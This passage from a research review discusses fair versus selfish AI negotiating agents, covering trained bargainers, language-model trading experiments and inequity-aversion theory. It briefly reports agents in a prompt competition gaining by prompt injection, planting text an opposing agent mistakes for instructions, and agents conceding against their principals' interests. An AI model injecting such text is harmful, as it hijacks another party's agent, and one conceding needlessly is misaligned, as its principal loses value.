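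The selfish training partner was much more stubborn. If the two agents exchanged 20 messages without agreeing, both got zero, so the agent in training had to learn when to compromise. When it bargained with people, it reached more deals than the other selfish agents, and often better ones. In one deal, the person valued only the book, at 10 points, while the agent wanted the ball and hats. The agent first asked for the book as well, then settled for the ball and two hats. It got 7 points and the person got all 10.

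Among the agents that trained with the selfish partner, the fair reward has no visible advantage. The selfish agent scored 5.90, close to the fair agent's 5.80, and the people who faced the selfish agent also did better. The fair reward helped most when the practice partner was too compliant. Taking everything from such a partner earns a selfish agent 10, but it earns a fair agent only 2.5, less than it would get from an even split. The fair agent therefore has no incentive to learn to demand everything, and the three fair agents performed about equally well regardless of which partner they had trained with.

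The 2018 experiment shows a similar effect. When the two kinds of prosocial agent met, the one that had trained with a selfish partner scored 0.68 and the other 0.51, although both had the same objective. That gap of 0.17 is about as large as the 0.18 gap between the selfish agent and the prosocial agent it had trained with. Training with a selfish partner can therefore make a fair agent a better negotiator.

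Agents trained against a fair partner learned to exploit fairness. Chawla and colleagues ran 388 conversations between each pair of agents, and the selfish agents that had practised on compliant partners took advantage of the fair ones. When two of these selfish agents met, they usually deadlocked and scored very little. The agent trained on a fair partner also did worst with people, so its tactics for exploiting fair software didn't work on them.

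These results don't show how trained fairness would hold up against deliberate lying. The simulator calculated the fair reward from both sides' true points, which an agent can't see in a real negotiation. People in the second experiment could have misled the agent about what they wanted, but each had only one conversation and didn't know how the agent had been trained. Chawla and colleagues also appear to have compared only one trained model for each combination of reward and partner, so another training run might have changed the ranking of agents with similar scores.

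### Aiming for equal gains or total welfare

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built an agent that aims for the egalitarian solution when it sells a used car. The seller won't go below $12,500 and the buyer won't go above $13,500, but neither knows the other's limit. A price of $13,000 would divide the $1,000 surplus equally.

The agent repeatedly estimates the surplus from the offers so far. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, suggests five possible offers, and a second network, trained on practice games, predicts how good the results would be. The agent searches through ways the bargaining could continue and chooses the most promising offer, which GPT-3.5 then puts into words.

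The reward is based on the smaller of the two sides' gains, after subtracting $100 from each because people may refuse a deal that brings them almost nothing. It is positive if the agent gets at least half the surplus and negative otherwise. When the agent is the seller, a price of $13,000 therefore scores 400, $13,200 scores 200, and $12,800 scores −200. Oddly, if the formula is taken literally, a seller already getting less than half can improve its score by giving away more, since a price of $12,700 scores −100.

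Thirty people each bargained with the fair seller and with GPT-4, a stronger language model that had only been told to sell the car. The fair seller's average price was $13,032, a gain of $532 for its principal, while GPT-4's was $12,702, a gain of $202. In this case, aiming for fairness made the agent tougher, because GPT-4 had been giving away most of the surplus.

GPT-4 is a weak benchmark for selfishness, though. Shea and Yu also ran 100 simulated sales for each of several sellers, with GPT-4 as the buyer. The fair seller averaged $13,062 per completed sale, about $160 to $180 less than the best alternatives, which were a seller trained on records of human haggling ($13,224) and a version of GPT-4 that had refined its instructions through practice ($13,242).

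Shea and Yu also excluded some conversations from the human results. They removed those in which people walked away from a profitable price, all of which were with GPT-4. They also removed those in which their own system misread or misstated a price, including every case where it agreed to sell below its limit. The results are a fair test of the strategy when the software works, but a principal would also bear the consequences of its errors.

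The fair seller's target protects it from an ordinary buyer, but on its last turn the seller will accept any price above $12,600. A patient buyer who knew this could keep $900 of the $1,000 surplus by waiting. Shea and Yu acknowledge that someone could exploit their strategy.

An agent can also care about the total gain without caring how equally it is divided. Stern, Kraus and Sarne (2022), in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, gave their agent HerbT+ this goal:

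*β* × (average payoff of all parties) + (1 − *β*) × (own payoff).

With *β* = 0 the agent is selfish, and with *β* = 1 it counts everyone equally. In a negotiation among three parties, *β* = ½ means that each opponent's payoff counts a quarter as much as the agent's own. Stern and colleagues designed the strategy by hand, so fairness was part of the agent's objective but not of a training reward. The agent learns only to predict which offers its opponents will accept, and it treats a high chance of acceptance as a sign that the opponent gains a lot.

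An earlier version of HerbT+, with *β* = 1, competed in the 2018 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a contest between programs from different research groups. It won the social-welfare category for repeated negotiations among several parties. In a later test with 63 opponents from past contests, HerbT+ achieved higher average welfare than 15 leading agents in six of seven scenarios. The exception was the only scenario with no penalty for delay.

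HerbT+ won largely because it settled early. In the scenario with the largest penalty for delay, its deals were worth 0.354 per party after the penalty, compared with 0.271 for the runner-up, Atlas3. Before the penalty, Atlas3's deals were slightly better, at 0.589 compared with 0.586. HerbT+ finished after 85 rounds on average and Atlas3 after 108. Settling early benefits all parties, but a high average across the parties doesn't show that HerbT+'s own principal did well.

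### Language models since 2025

Researchers can now fine-tune a language model that can already negotiate, training it further on a narrower set of examples to change its goals. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained a self-interested version and a moral version, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

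The self-interested version was trained on examples that maximized its own expected payoff. The moral version was trained on examples that gave equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player used the same strategy. This follows the Kantian idea of acting as you would want everyone to act. That isn't quite the same as caring about the other player's payoff, so the moral version is fair only in a loose sense.

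The training clearly changed how the models played the prisoner's dilemma. The original GPT-4o returned the other player's cooperation 98% of the time, the moral version 89% and the self-interested version never. But the self-interest did not carry over well to bargaining. In an ultimatum game, one player offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and if the second player refuses, both get 10. A self-interested player should therefore accept 15 points. The self-interested model never did, and it accepted 20 points only 14% of the time. The original GPT-4o accepted 15 points 54% of the time, and people accepted 81% of the time.

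The moral version didn't follow its formula in this game either. It always proposed an equal split, although its moral term gives no reason to prefer an equal split to an unequal one. Each player is equally likely to be in either role, so if everyone proposed 85–15 splits and accepted them, players would average 50 points, the same as with equal splits. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will bargain according to an objective it learned in a different game.

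Lu and colleagues also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the instructions encouraged high prices, two moral agents set lower prices than two self-interested ones. When the instructions encouraged competition, the moral agents set prices below the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price. This helped customers but hurt the firms the agents worked for. Each pairing had only three runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

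Several projects from 2026 train language models to do well for one side. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewards a mid-sized model for its economic results. The trained model reportedly obtained more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4, and still did well against unfamiliar and hostile opponents. This suggests that an agent trained selfishly can succeed against opponents other than its practice partner. The reward in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) also measures what each role obtains, but it adjusts for the best deal realistically available, so an agent in a weak position can still earn a high score.

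*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers on their own payoff from contracts with seven to ten issues. The buyer they train against is a language model that doesn't learn and has no reward of its own. This set-up resembles the one that produced stubborn agents in the 2023 experiment, and whether it produces them again depends on how readily the buyer refuses bad terms. The study varies the sellers' model size and how quickly they learn, but they all have the same selfish objective.

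The reward for a failed negotiation affects how an agent behaves. In one study, a seller receives a fixed penalty if there is no deal. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains models to reconcile conflicting values rather than divide a surplus, gives them a reward of zero when a negotiation fails. During training, the share of its negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 92% to 97%.

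An agent that reaches more deals can leave its principal worse off. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that models trained to copy good examples were selective about the deals they accepted, while reinforcement learning pushed them towards closing deals. Suppose A can rent other machines worth 20 hours. A's agent should reject an offer of 15 hours, but a large enough penalty for failing to reach a deal would teach it to accept, whether its objective was selfish or fair.

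## How do today's language-model agents divide a surplus?

Most people who use a bargaining agent will take a general-purpose language model rather than train their own, and perhaps tell it how hard to bargain. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of model clearly affects what a principal gets, while the effect of instructions is less certain. Some models also conceded more than they had to, which can look like fairness to the party that benefits.

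### When one side has the better model

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees in four markets run at the same time, with the same people and goods in each. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't learn which market counted until after a survey about all four.

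Each agent worked only from what its person had said in an interview of less than ten minutes. Claude asked each person what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted the agent to negotiate. The software then picked agents at random to post items, make offers or close deals. Every agent had $100 to spend.

Anthropic compared how the same people and the same items fared under the two models.

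| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | Could the gap be due to chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Unlikely |
| Price a seller got for the same item | $2.68 more | Unlikely |
| Price a buyer paid for the same item | $2.45 less | Unlikely |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | Easily |

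The price gaps were sizable relative to the median price of $12. The average participant made about three sales and three purchases in each version, so someone whose agent was Haiku would have lost roughly $15 on prices and missed some deals.

The estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic points out that the completed deals were not a random sample, and that Opus may have been better at finding promising trading partners. This seems to have happened with a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked $60 for it and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. Most of the difference came from the asking price and competition between buyers, and little from how well either agent resisted pressure.

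A broken folding bike gives a closer comparison, because the same two people traded it both times. A Haiku agent sold it for $38, and an Opus agent sold it for $65. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent also ran on Opus. It said it could spend up to $100, and the seller's agent asked for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed to problems with the tires and latch and offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference.

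A price of $65 splits the difference between the two offers, but it divides the surplus equally only if the asking price was as far above the seller's real limit as the bid was below the buyer's. If the seller's agent had asked for $95 and the buyer's agent had still offered $55, the midpoint would have been $75. An agent that habitually meets the other side halfway therefore does worse against an opponent that opens with a more extreme demand.

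The participants didn't clearly notice who had the better agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. But an average near 4 could hide many lopsided deals if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, because deals that favoured an Opus seller and deals that favoured an Opus buyer would pull the average in opposite directions.

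Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus version and 11 the Haiku version. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realize they are worse off. That may be true, but this split is also what one would expect if about 60% of people preferred their results with Opus, so a larger survey might well find that people do notice.

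### Does telling an agent to be tough help?

Some of the 69 employees asked for a friendly agent because the other traders were their colleagues. Others wanted theirs to bargain hard and start with very low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive tactics, then checked whether their agents did better.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After accounting for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance. The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to act like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its posts and negotiations.

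Instructions may still make a difference. The estimate for buyers is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50. A saving of $3 would be larger than the $2.45 that a buyer saved by having Opus instead of Haiku. People also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, such as owning things that were harder to sell.

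Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The study found that people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* describes the results as more varied than when people negotiated with each other directly, although one might expect agents to make results more alike.

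*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so only the instructions varied. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether, and could walk away without a deal. Entrants had five days to test and improve their final prompts, so they prepared them far more carefully than someone prepares a remark in a ten-minute interview.

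The prompts made a consistent difference. When the researchers resampled the results of a preliminary round, 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. Every agent used the same model, so only the prompts could explain such a stable ranking.

To find out which instructions helped, Vaccaro and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals in every kind of negotiation tested. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points for their own side and created more total value.

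Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more than less dominant ones. Warm agents also no longer created significantly more value, so warmth seems to have helped mainly by preventing impasse. This matters for fair agents because people often hope that a considerate negotiator will find better trades, such as a higher rent in return for an earlier moving date.

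Warm agents may have earned less per deal partly because they reached extra deals with difficult opponents, so the lower earnings don't prove that they gave more away. Suppose ten easy opponents would each settle on terms worth 50 points to the agent, and ten tough ones on terms worth 20. A cold agent that reaches deals with only the easy opponents averages 50 points per deal and earns 500 in total. A warm agent that gets the same terms from the easy opponents but also reaches deals with the tough ones averages 35 per deal and earns 700 in total.

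A warm agent can still have a selfish objective, because warmth describes only how it behaves. The contest gave entrants a selfish reason to be pleasant. It scored agents on the impression they left with the other side, as well as on the value they claimed, the value they created, and how quickly they reached agreement. A principal who wants only points might reasonably choose a warm agent for a negotiation over several issues.

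Those impressions came from other agents, and people might react differently. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people took part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents. Their ratings correlated with those from AI counterparts at 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Warmth therefore probably helps with people too, though an agent's reaction is only a rough guide to a person's.

The competition could not isolate the effect of warmth because entrants wrote their own prompts, and those who asked for empathy may also have written clearer instructions about prices. The winning entry combined traditional advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to language models. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that agents could gain from prompt injection, which means planting text that the opposing agent may mistake for an instruction. This exploits a weakness in the software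 and has little to do with whether the target is fair or selfish.

In Anthropic's later experiment, Project Swap, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude agents traded the books on an open trading floor. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Re-running a market with the same readers and books removes much of the uncertainty that comes from comparing different groups of people. In the results, published in September 2026, the model again made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than its instructions did.

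This is better evidence than the first experiment provided, because the researchers chose the instructions themselves. But the apparent size of a model's effect depends on which models are compared, just as the effect of instructions depends on their wording. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are at the top and bottom of one company's range. For two principals who both use the latest model, instructions could matter more than anything else they control.

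### What the book traders didn't know

The market for books fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their readers. Anthropic found that they traded well once they were in the market. The agents' lack of knowledge limits what any instruction about fairness or toughness could achieve, since an agent gains nothing by bargaining hard for a book its reader doesn't want.

The agents ranked only 61% of book pairs the same way their reader did. As a rough calculation, suppose two agents swap books because each predicts that its own reader will prefer the other book. If each prediction has a 61% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, both readers get a book they like more in only about 37% of such swaps. One gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. The real figures would depend on which books the agents chose to trade, because they may have been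 more confident about some pairs than others.

This is a particular problem for a fair agent, because it can learn about the other reader mostly from that reader's agent, which is also guessing. If that agent is honest but wrong, a generous agent may give the other reader something they don't want. Interviewing each reader for longer might therefore improve the results more than instructing the agents to care about everyone.

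The earlier market had a similar problem. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but had not learned from the interview that he already had that snowboard.

### Conceding to get a deal

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, published in 2026, looks more closely at how agents reach a division by comparing people, language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. The language models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, so the results are more useful for learning how to study concessions than for judging what current models do.

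Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random from $0.10 to $1.00. The players take turns proposing to exchange some chips of one colour for some of another. If both of the others accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade. After nine proposals, each player's score is the increase in the value of their chips.

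The researchers recruited 216 people in the United States and paid them according to their gains. They then gave the same starting chips and values to groups of language models and to groups of the purpose-built program, which they call a Bayesian agent. This program lists the values the other players might have and crosses off those that conflict with the trades those players accept or refuse. On its turn, it proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

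Suppose such a program values a blue chip at $0.90 and knows nothing about the other two players' values. It could offer ten green chips for eight blue ones, a trade that would gain it $2.20. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the others would benefit from accepting, so the offer is worth $1.82 on average. If it instead offered nine green chips for ten blue ones, it would gain $4.50 with a 63% chance of acceptance, which makes the offer worth $2.82 on average. The greedier offer is the better choice even though it fails more than a third of the time, because a refusal uses up only one turn.

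The groups differed both in how much they gained and in how they traded.

| Players | Share of the greatest possible total gain | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% to 80% | Ask for more chips than they offer, with frequent refusals |
| People | 54% to 69%, together with GPT-4o | Offer about as many chips as they ask for |
| GPT-4o | 54% to 69%, together with people | Gain little or lose value for the proposer, and other agents usually accept |
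| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% to 45% | Similar to GPT-4o's |

The ranges cover three versions of the game, with two, three or four colours. Nobody could expect to reach 100%, because the players had to discover each other's values through trading. The researchers also tried more elaborate prompts that had the language models generate several proposals and choose the best one, but this didn't improve their results much.

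People and GPT-4o ended up with nearly the same total gains despite trading very differently. One reason is that generous terms don't reduce the total gain. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20, another values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first player gives one blue chip for one green, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40, for a total of $0.70. If the first player instead gives five blue chips for one green, the first loses $0.50 and the second gains $4.00, so the total gain rises to $3.50 even though the first player loses money.

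In a group of only GPT-4o agents, each one would likely receive concessions as well as make them. Being too generous would hurt an agent only if it met a tougher opponent. The experiment never mixed different kinds of player, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o would have lost to a Bayesian agent or a person.

Agents that accepted too readily also missed better trades within the group. In one game, a player valued blue chips at $0.30 and red ones at $0.10. On the first turn, it gave nine red chips for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the second turn, another player offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have gained it $2.00, but it had only one red chip left. The researchers call this a forced regret, and GPT-4o had many of them because it committed its chips early. Some forced regrets are bad luck, since a player can't know what offers will come later.

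The human proposals were fair in the simple sense that they exchanged equal numbers of chips, which does not necessarily divide the gains equally. A player who values blue at $0.45 gains only $0.05 by swapping a blue chip for a green one, while a partner who values blue at $0.95 gains $0.45. But players can trade equal numbers of chips without knowing anyone else's values, which they would need to know to divide the gains equally. In a survey afterwards, some participants said they had tried to be fair, while twice as many mentioned profit. Neither approach was associated with better results.

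### Fairness or weak bargaining?

A language model that gives five chips for one might care about the other player, be bad at trading, or have learned from its training that agreement is good in itself. The chip experiment paper suggests that training on cooperative conversations could produce this preference for agreement, along with risk aversion and a dislike of unequal outcomes. It acknowledges that the experiment's design can't separate social norms from limits in reasoning.

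If a model concedes because it bargains badly, a stronger model should concede less, and a principal who wanted fairness would lose it by upgrading. If it concedes out of concern for the other side, a stronger model might be just as generous but better at working out what the other side needs.

Waste can help tell these explanations apart. A fair agent may accept a smaller share, but it has no reason to leave both sides worse off than necessary. In the game with three colours, GPT-4o groups captured about 62% of the possible gains, while the Bayesian agents captured at least 74% in every version with the same information. GPT-4o's proposals were too lopsided for the shortfall to come from a strict fairness rule that blocked good trades, so at least some of the gap comes from weaker play.

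The losing trades need a different test, because an agent that cared about everyone's total gain might accept them on purpose. The average value of a blue chip is $0.55, so an agent that values blue at $0.20 can expect to raise the total by giving blue chips away, while an agent that values blue at $0.90 would lower it on average. A model that makes losing offers mostly with chips it values below $0.55 could therefore be acting out of concern for the total, but if it is just as ready to lose on chips it values highly, it is more likely to be making mistakes. Researchers could check this in the game records.

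Changing what the agent knows about the other side would be a more direct test. In the machine-time example, an agent for A that wants equal gains should give B about 67 hours if it learns that B earns 0.5 an hour, and about 33 if it learns that B earns 2. An agent that cares only about A but gives in under pressure would have no reason to offer less in the second case. If an agent concedes about the same number of hours whatever it learns about B's profits, it is not trying to equalize gains.

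Researchers could also remove the bargaining by telling A's agent that it alone decides how to divide the hours and that B cannot refuse. An agent that takes nearly everything here but gives up half when B's agent argues with it is probably conceding to pressure. One that gives up half in both cases is more likely to be fair. Researchers would need to tell the agent whose interests it represents but leave it free to be generous, because a model told to maximize A's profit might take everything out of obedience.

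Switching sides also helps distinguish fairness from weak bargaining. An agent that wants equal gains should propose the same division whichever firm it represents, while a weak bargainer will get a poor deal for either one. Haiku 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.5 on both sides of the market, selling the same items for less and paying more for them. This fits weaker bargaining better than a stronger commitment to fair prices. Haiku could also care more about the other side than Opus does, but nothing else in the results supports that explanation.

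There is also some evidence that older models, at least, prefer equal splits for their own sake. In the ultimatum game that Lu and colleagues used, GPT-4o refused an offer of 15 points almost half the time, even though refusing left it with 10. It didn't have to outwit anyone or plan for a second round, so a lack of bargaining skill doesn't explain the refusals. GPT-4o may have picked up a norm against unequal divisions from human writing, or it may have misjudged a simple choice. But it also made trades that cost it money in another game, so neither explanation covers everything it did.

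For newer models, the best clue so far comes from the Osaka experiment, in which GPT-5.4 made counteroffers that left its principal worse off than accepting the person's opening offer would have. These counteroffers gave the person an average of 58 points out of 100. An agent committed to equal shares would have offered 50, and a skilled selfish agent would have foreseen the loss from delay and accepted the opening offer. GPT-5.4 seems to have rejected offers it considered too low without working out how to get anything better for its principal.

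## Can an agent be fair and still hard to exploit?

Refusing a low offer, as GPT-5.4 did in the Osaka experiment, usually leaves the refuser worse off in that negotiation, but it can protect a fair agent if opponents expect the refusal and make better offers to avoid it. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways for a fair agent to refuse, which differ in how much surplus they waste and in what the agent must know about the other side.

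### An agent that dislikes being behind

An agent that simply puts a positive weight *w* on the other side's payoff never turns down a final offer, however lopsided. If B demands 80 hours and will take nothing less, A's agent compares 20 + 40*w* from accepting with 0 from refusing, so it accepts whatever the weight. To refuse such an offer, the agent needs a reason to prefer no deal to a bad one.

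Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, supplied such a reason. They were trying to explain why people often treat each other fairly in experiments, and they proposed that some people dislike inequality in either direction, an attitude now called inequity aversion. For two parties, the score of a deal is:

score = own payoff − *a* × (amount behind the other side) − *b* × (amount ahead of the other side).

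Here *a* and *b* measure the agent's dislike of being behind and of being ahead. (They are not the firms' payoffs, as they were in earlier formulas.)

Suppose the parties are dividing a sum of 1 and the agent gets a final offer of *s*, which is less than half. The other side would keep 1 − *s*, so the agent would be behind by 1 − 2*s*, and the deal scores *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). An impasse leaves both sides with nothing and scores 0. The agent therefore accepts only if *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) is at least 0, which rearranges to:

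*s* ≥ *a* / (1 + 2*a*).

With *a* = 1 the smallest acceptable share is one third, as the tutorial *Fehr-Schmidt inequality aversion* also shows. It rises to 40% with *a* = 2 and 48% with *a* = 10, and it stays below half however large *a* is. An opponent who knows *a* can offer exactly the minimum, so an agent with *a* = 1 limits its losses but may still end up with only a third of the surplus. An agent with a higher *a* gets better offers from opponents who know its value, but it reaches an impasse more often with opponents who don't.

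*b* matters when the agent has more than its partner. Giving away one unit of money costs the agent 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so it does this only if *b* is above one half. Chawla and colleagues trained agents with a fair reward that uses the same formula, with *a* and *b* both set to 0.75. At those values, the smallest acceptable share of a sum of money is 30%.

The protection is weaker for a party that gains more from each unit. If B demands 80 hours, the payoffs are (20, 40) and A is behind by 20. An agent for A with *a* = 1 gives this deal a score of 0, so it has no reason to refuse even B's most extreme demand. With *a* = 2, it would refuse anything below 25 hours. An agent for B with *a* = 1 would hold out for at least 50 hours, because B earns so little per hour that it falls behind quickly.

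Refusal also fails to deter low offers when the other side can deal with someone else. Fehr and Schmidt noted that people exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. Suppose a seller offers 10% of the surplus to one of two buyers, and the second buyer would take it. If the first buyer's agent refuses, it gets nothing and the seller still keeps 90%, so the agent ends up further behind the seller than if it had accepted. In a market full of compliant agents, an inequity-averse agent may have to accept the same bad terms as everyone else.

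### How people respond to low offers

In the simplest ultimatum game, both sides get nothing if the responder refuses the proposer's offer. The wiki article *Ultimatum Game* gives acceptance rates from one study with $10 at stake. The last column shows each rate multiplied by what the proposer would keep.

| Offer to responder | Share of responders who accept | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
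| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A selfish proposer who knew these rates would offer an even split. Most proposers seem to understand this, since 85% offer at least $4. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz with tempting wrong answers, were slightly easier to exploit. The article reports that about 92% of them accepted $4, so a proposer who faced only such people would earn about $5.52 on average by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5.

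Inequity aversion explains many of these refusals, but not all the evidence. People are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter prohibited the proposer from offering more, even though the split is just as unequal. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder would refuse 60% only if *b* were above 3, an implausibly strong dislike of being ahead. The textbook suggests that these responders may have wanted to avoid a debt they would find hard to repay.

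Both findings suggest that people respond to how the other side treats them as well as to the final amounts. Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), based a theory on the idea that people help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In effect, they put a positive weight on a kind opponent's payoff and a negative weight on an unkind one's. If B demands 80 hours when it could easily have asked for less, an agent for A with a weight of −0.6 scores the deal at 20 − 24 = −4 and refuses. The same agent could be generous to an opponent that made a reasonable offer.

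Rabin showed that if two players are each minimizing the other's payoff, and neither could raise its own material payoff by acting differently, the outcome is also an equilibrium between reciprocal players. Two reciprocal agents that expect hostility can therefore get stuck in a feud, with each one's behaviour confirming what the other expected.

An opponent can also exploit the allowance people make for a proposer who has no choice. B's agent can say that its instructions forbid it to leave A more than 20 hours. This may be true, because B's principal can write the instructions that way on purpose. *Ultimatum Game* suggests responding differently to a limit that somebody designed than to one that nature imposed. It makes sense to refuse, at least some of the time, when a robot is built to demand 90%, but there is no point in refusing a field's harvest because it is small. A's agent may not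 be able to tell whether B's principal chose the limit or had no alternative.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Refusing any offer below a fixed threshold is a poor defence against exploitation when agents have slightly different ideas of fairness. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 units on behalf of A and B. A's agent refuses anything below 5, and B's agent sincerely thinks A's fair share is 4.99. If neither concedes, they lose all 10 units over a difference of 0.01.

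In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In his example, the fair outcome is 12 points each, and both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. The agent should refuse a deal of 9 for itself and 14 for the other side, because accepting would bring more such offers. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side gains nothing by insisting on its own view of fairness and both sides still do better than 8. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later forum post, generalizes this to games in which each player has a set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

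Sometimes no available deal has this property. If the only choice is to take or leave 3 units out of 10, the agent can create one by accepting at random. *Ultimatum Game* reports this as an informal suggestion that Yudkowsky made in private discussion. The agent accepts with a probability low enough that

probability of acceptance × what the other side would get < what the other side would get from a fair deal.

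If 5 units each is fair and the other side demands 7, the probability of accepting must be below 5/7, or about 0.71. The table uses probabilities that make larger demands slightly worse for whoever makes them.

| Other side's demand | Probability of acceptance | Other side's average payoff | Agent's average payoff | Average loss to impasse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 4.98 | 3.32 | 1.7 |
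| 7 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 2.10 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 4.0 |

An opponent that understands the table will ask for 5. If it sincerely thinks 6 is fair, the two will agree about five times out of six. On average they lose about a sixth of the surplus, and A's agent bears most of the loss, getting 3.3 instead of 5. This loss matters because neither side was trying to exploit the other.

Greedy proposers lose much less against the rule than against people. A proposer who asks people for $7 out of $10 averages $3.15, compared with 4.90 in the table. *Ultimatum Game* offers a reason for the harsher response. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, but some accept it with probability 0.9, so that the proposer averages $6.30 against them. If more than one responder in 14 is in the second group, and proposers can't tell the two groups apart, demanding $7 from everybody pays better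 than offering an even split. Some language models concede readily, so an agent that opponents can't distinguish from those models may have to refuse more often than the table suggests.

The agent must also stick to a refusal. If B can repeat its demand for 7 after a refusal and A's agent draws again, the overall chance of acceptance rises from 0.70 to 0.91. B then expects about 6.4, so the demand is worth making. B could get the same result by taking its demand to another agent that follows the same rule. Repeated bargaining helps ordinary negotiators find a compromise, but it weakens this defence unless the agent remembers the first draw and applies it to the second demand.

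After a refusal, A's principal would rather have the 3 units than nothing and will be tempted to overrule the agent. B also has to believe that the refusal came from a random draw and not from an agent holding out for more. A's principal could publish the rule and let a third party make the draw, but this deters only an opponent that learns the rule in time. If B's principal has already locked its agent into demanding 7, that agent can't lower its demand in response to the rule, and both sides lose the surplus 30% of the time.

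An agent that misjudges the size of the surplus can accept unfair offers or refuse fair ones. Suppose B knows that there are 12 units to divide and A's agent thinks there are 10. B can offer 5 and keep 7, and the agent will accept every time because the offer looks equal. If there are 10 units and A's agent thinks there are 12, it will mistake a fair offer of 5 for an attempt to keep 7 and refuse it with a probability of a little over one in seven.

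### When two fair agents disagree

Two agents can make incompatible demands even if both are honest and know all the facts. In the machine-time example, A's agent might follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and claim 55.6 hours, while B's agent follows the egalitarian rule and claims 66.7. Together they claim about 122 hours, but only 100 are available.

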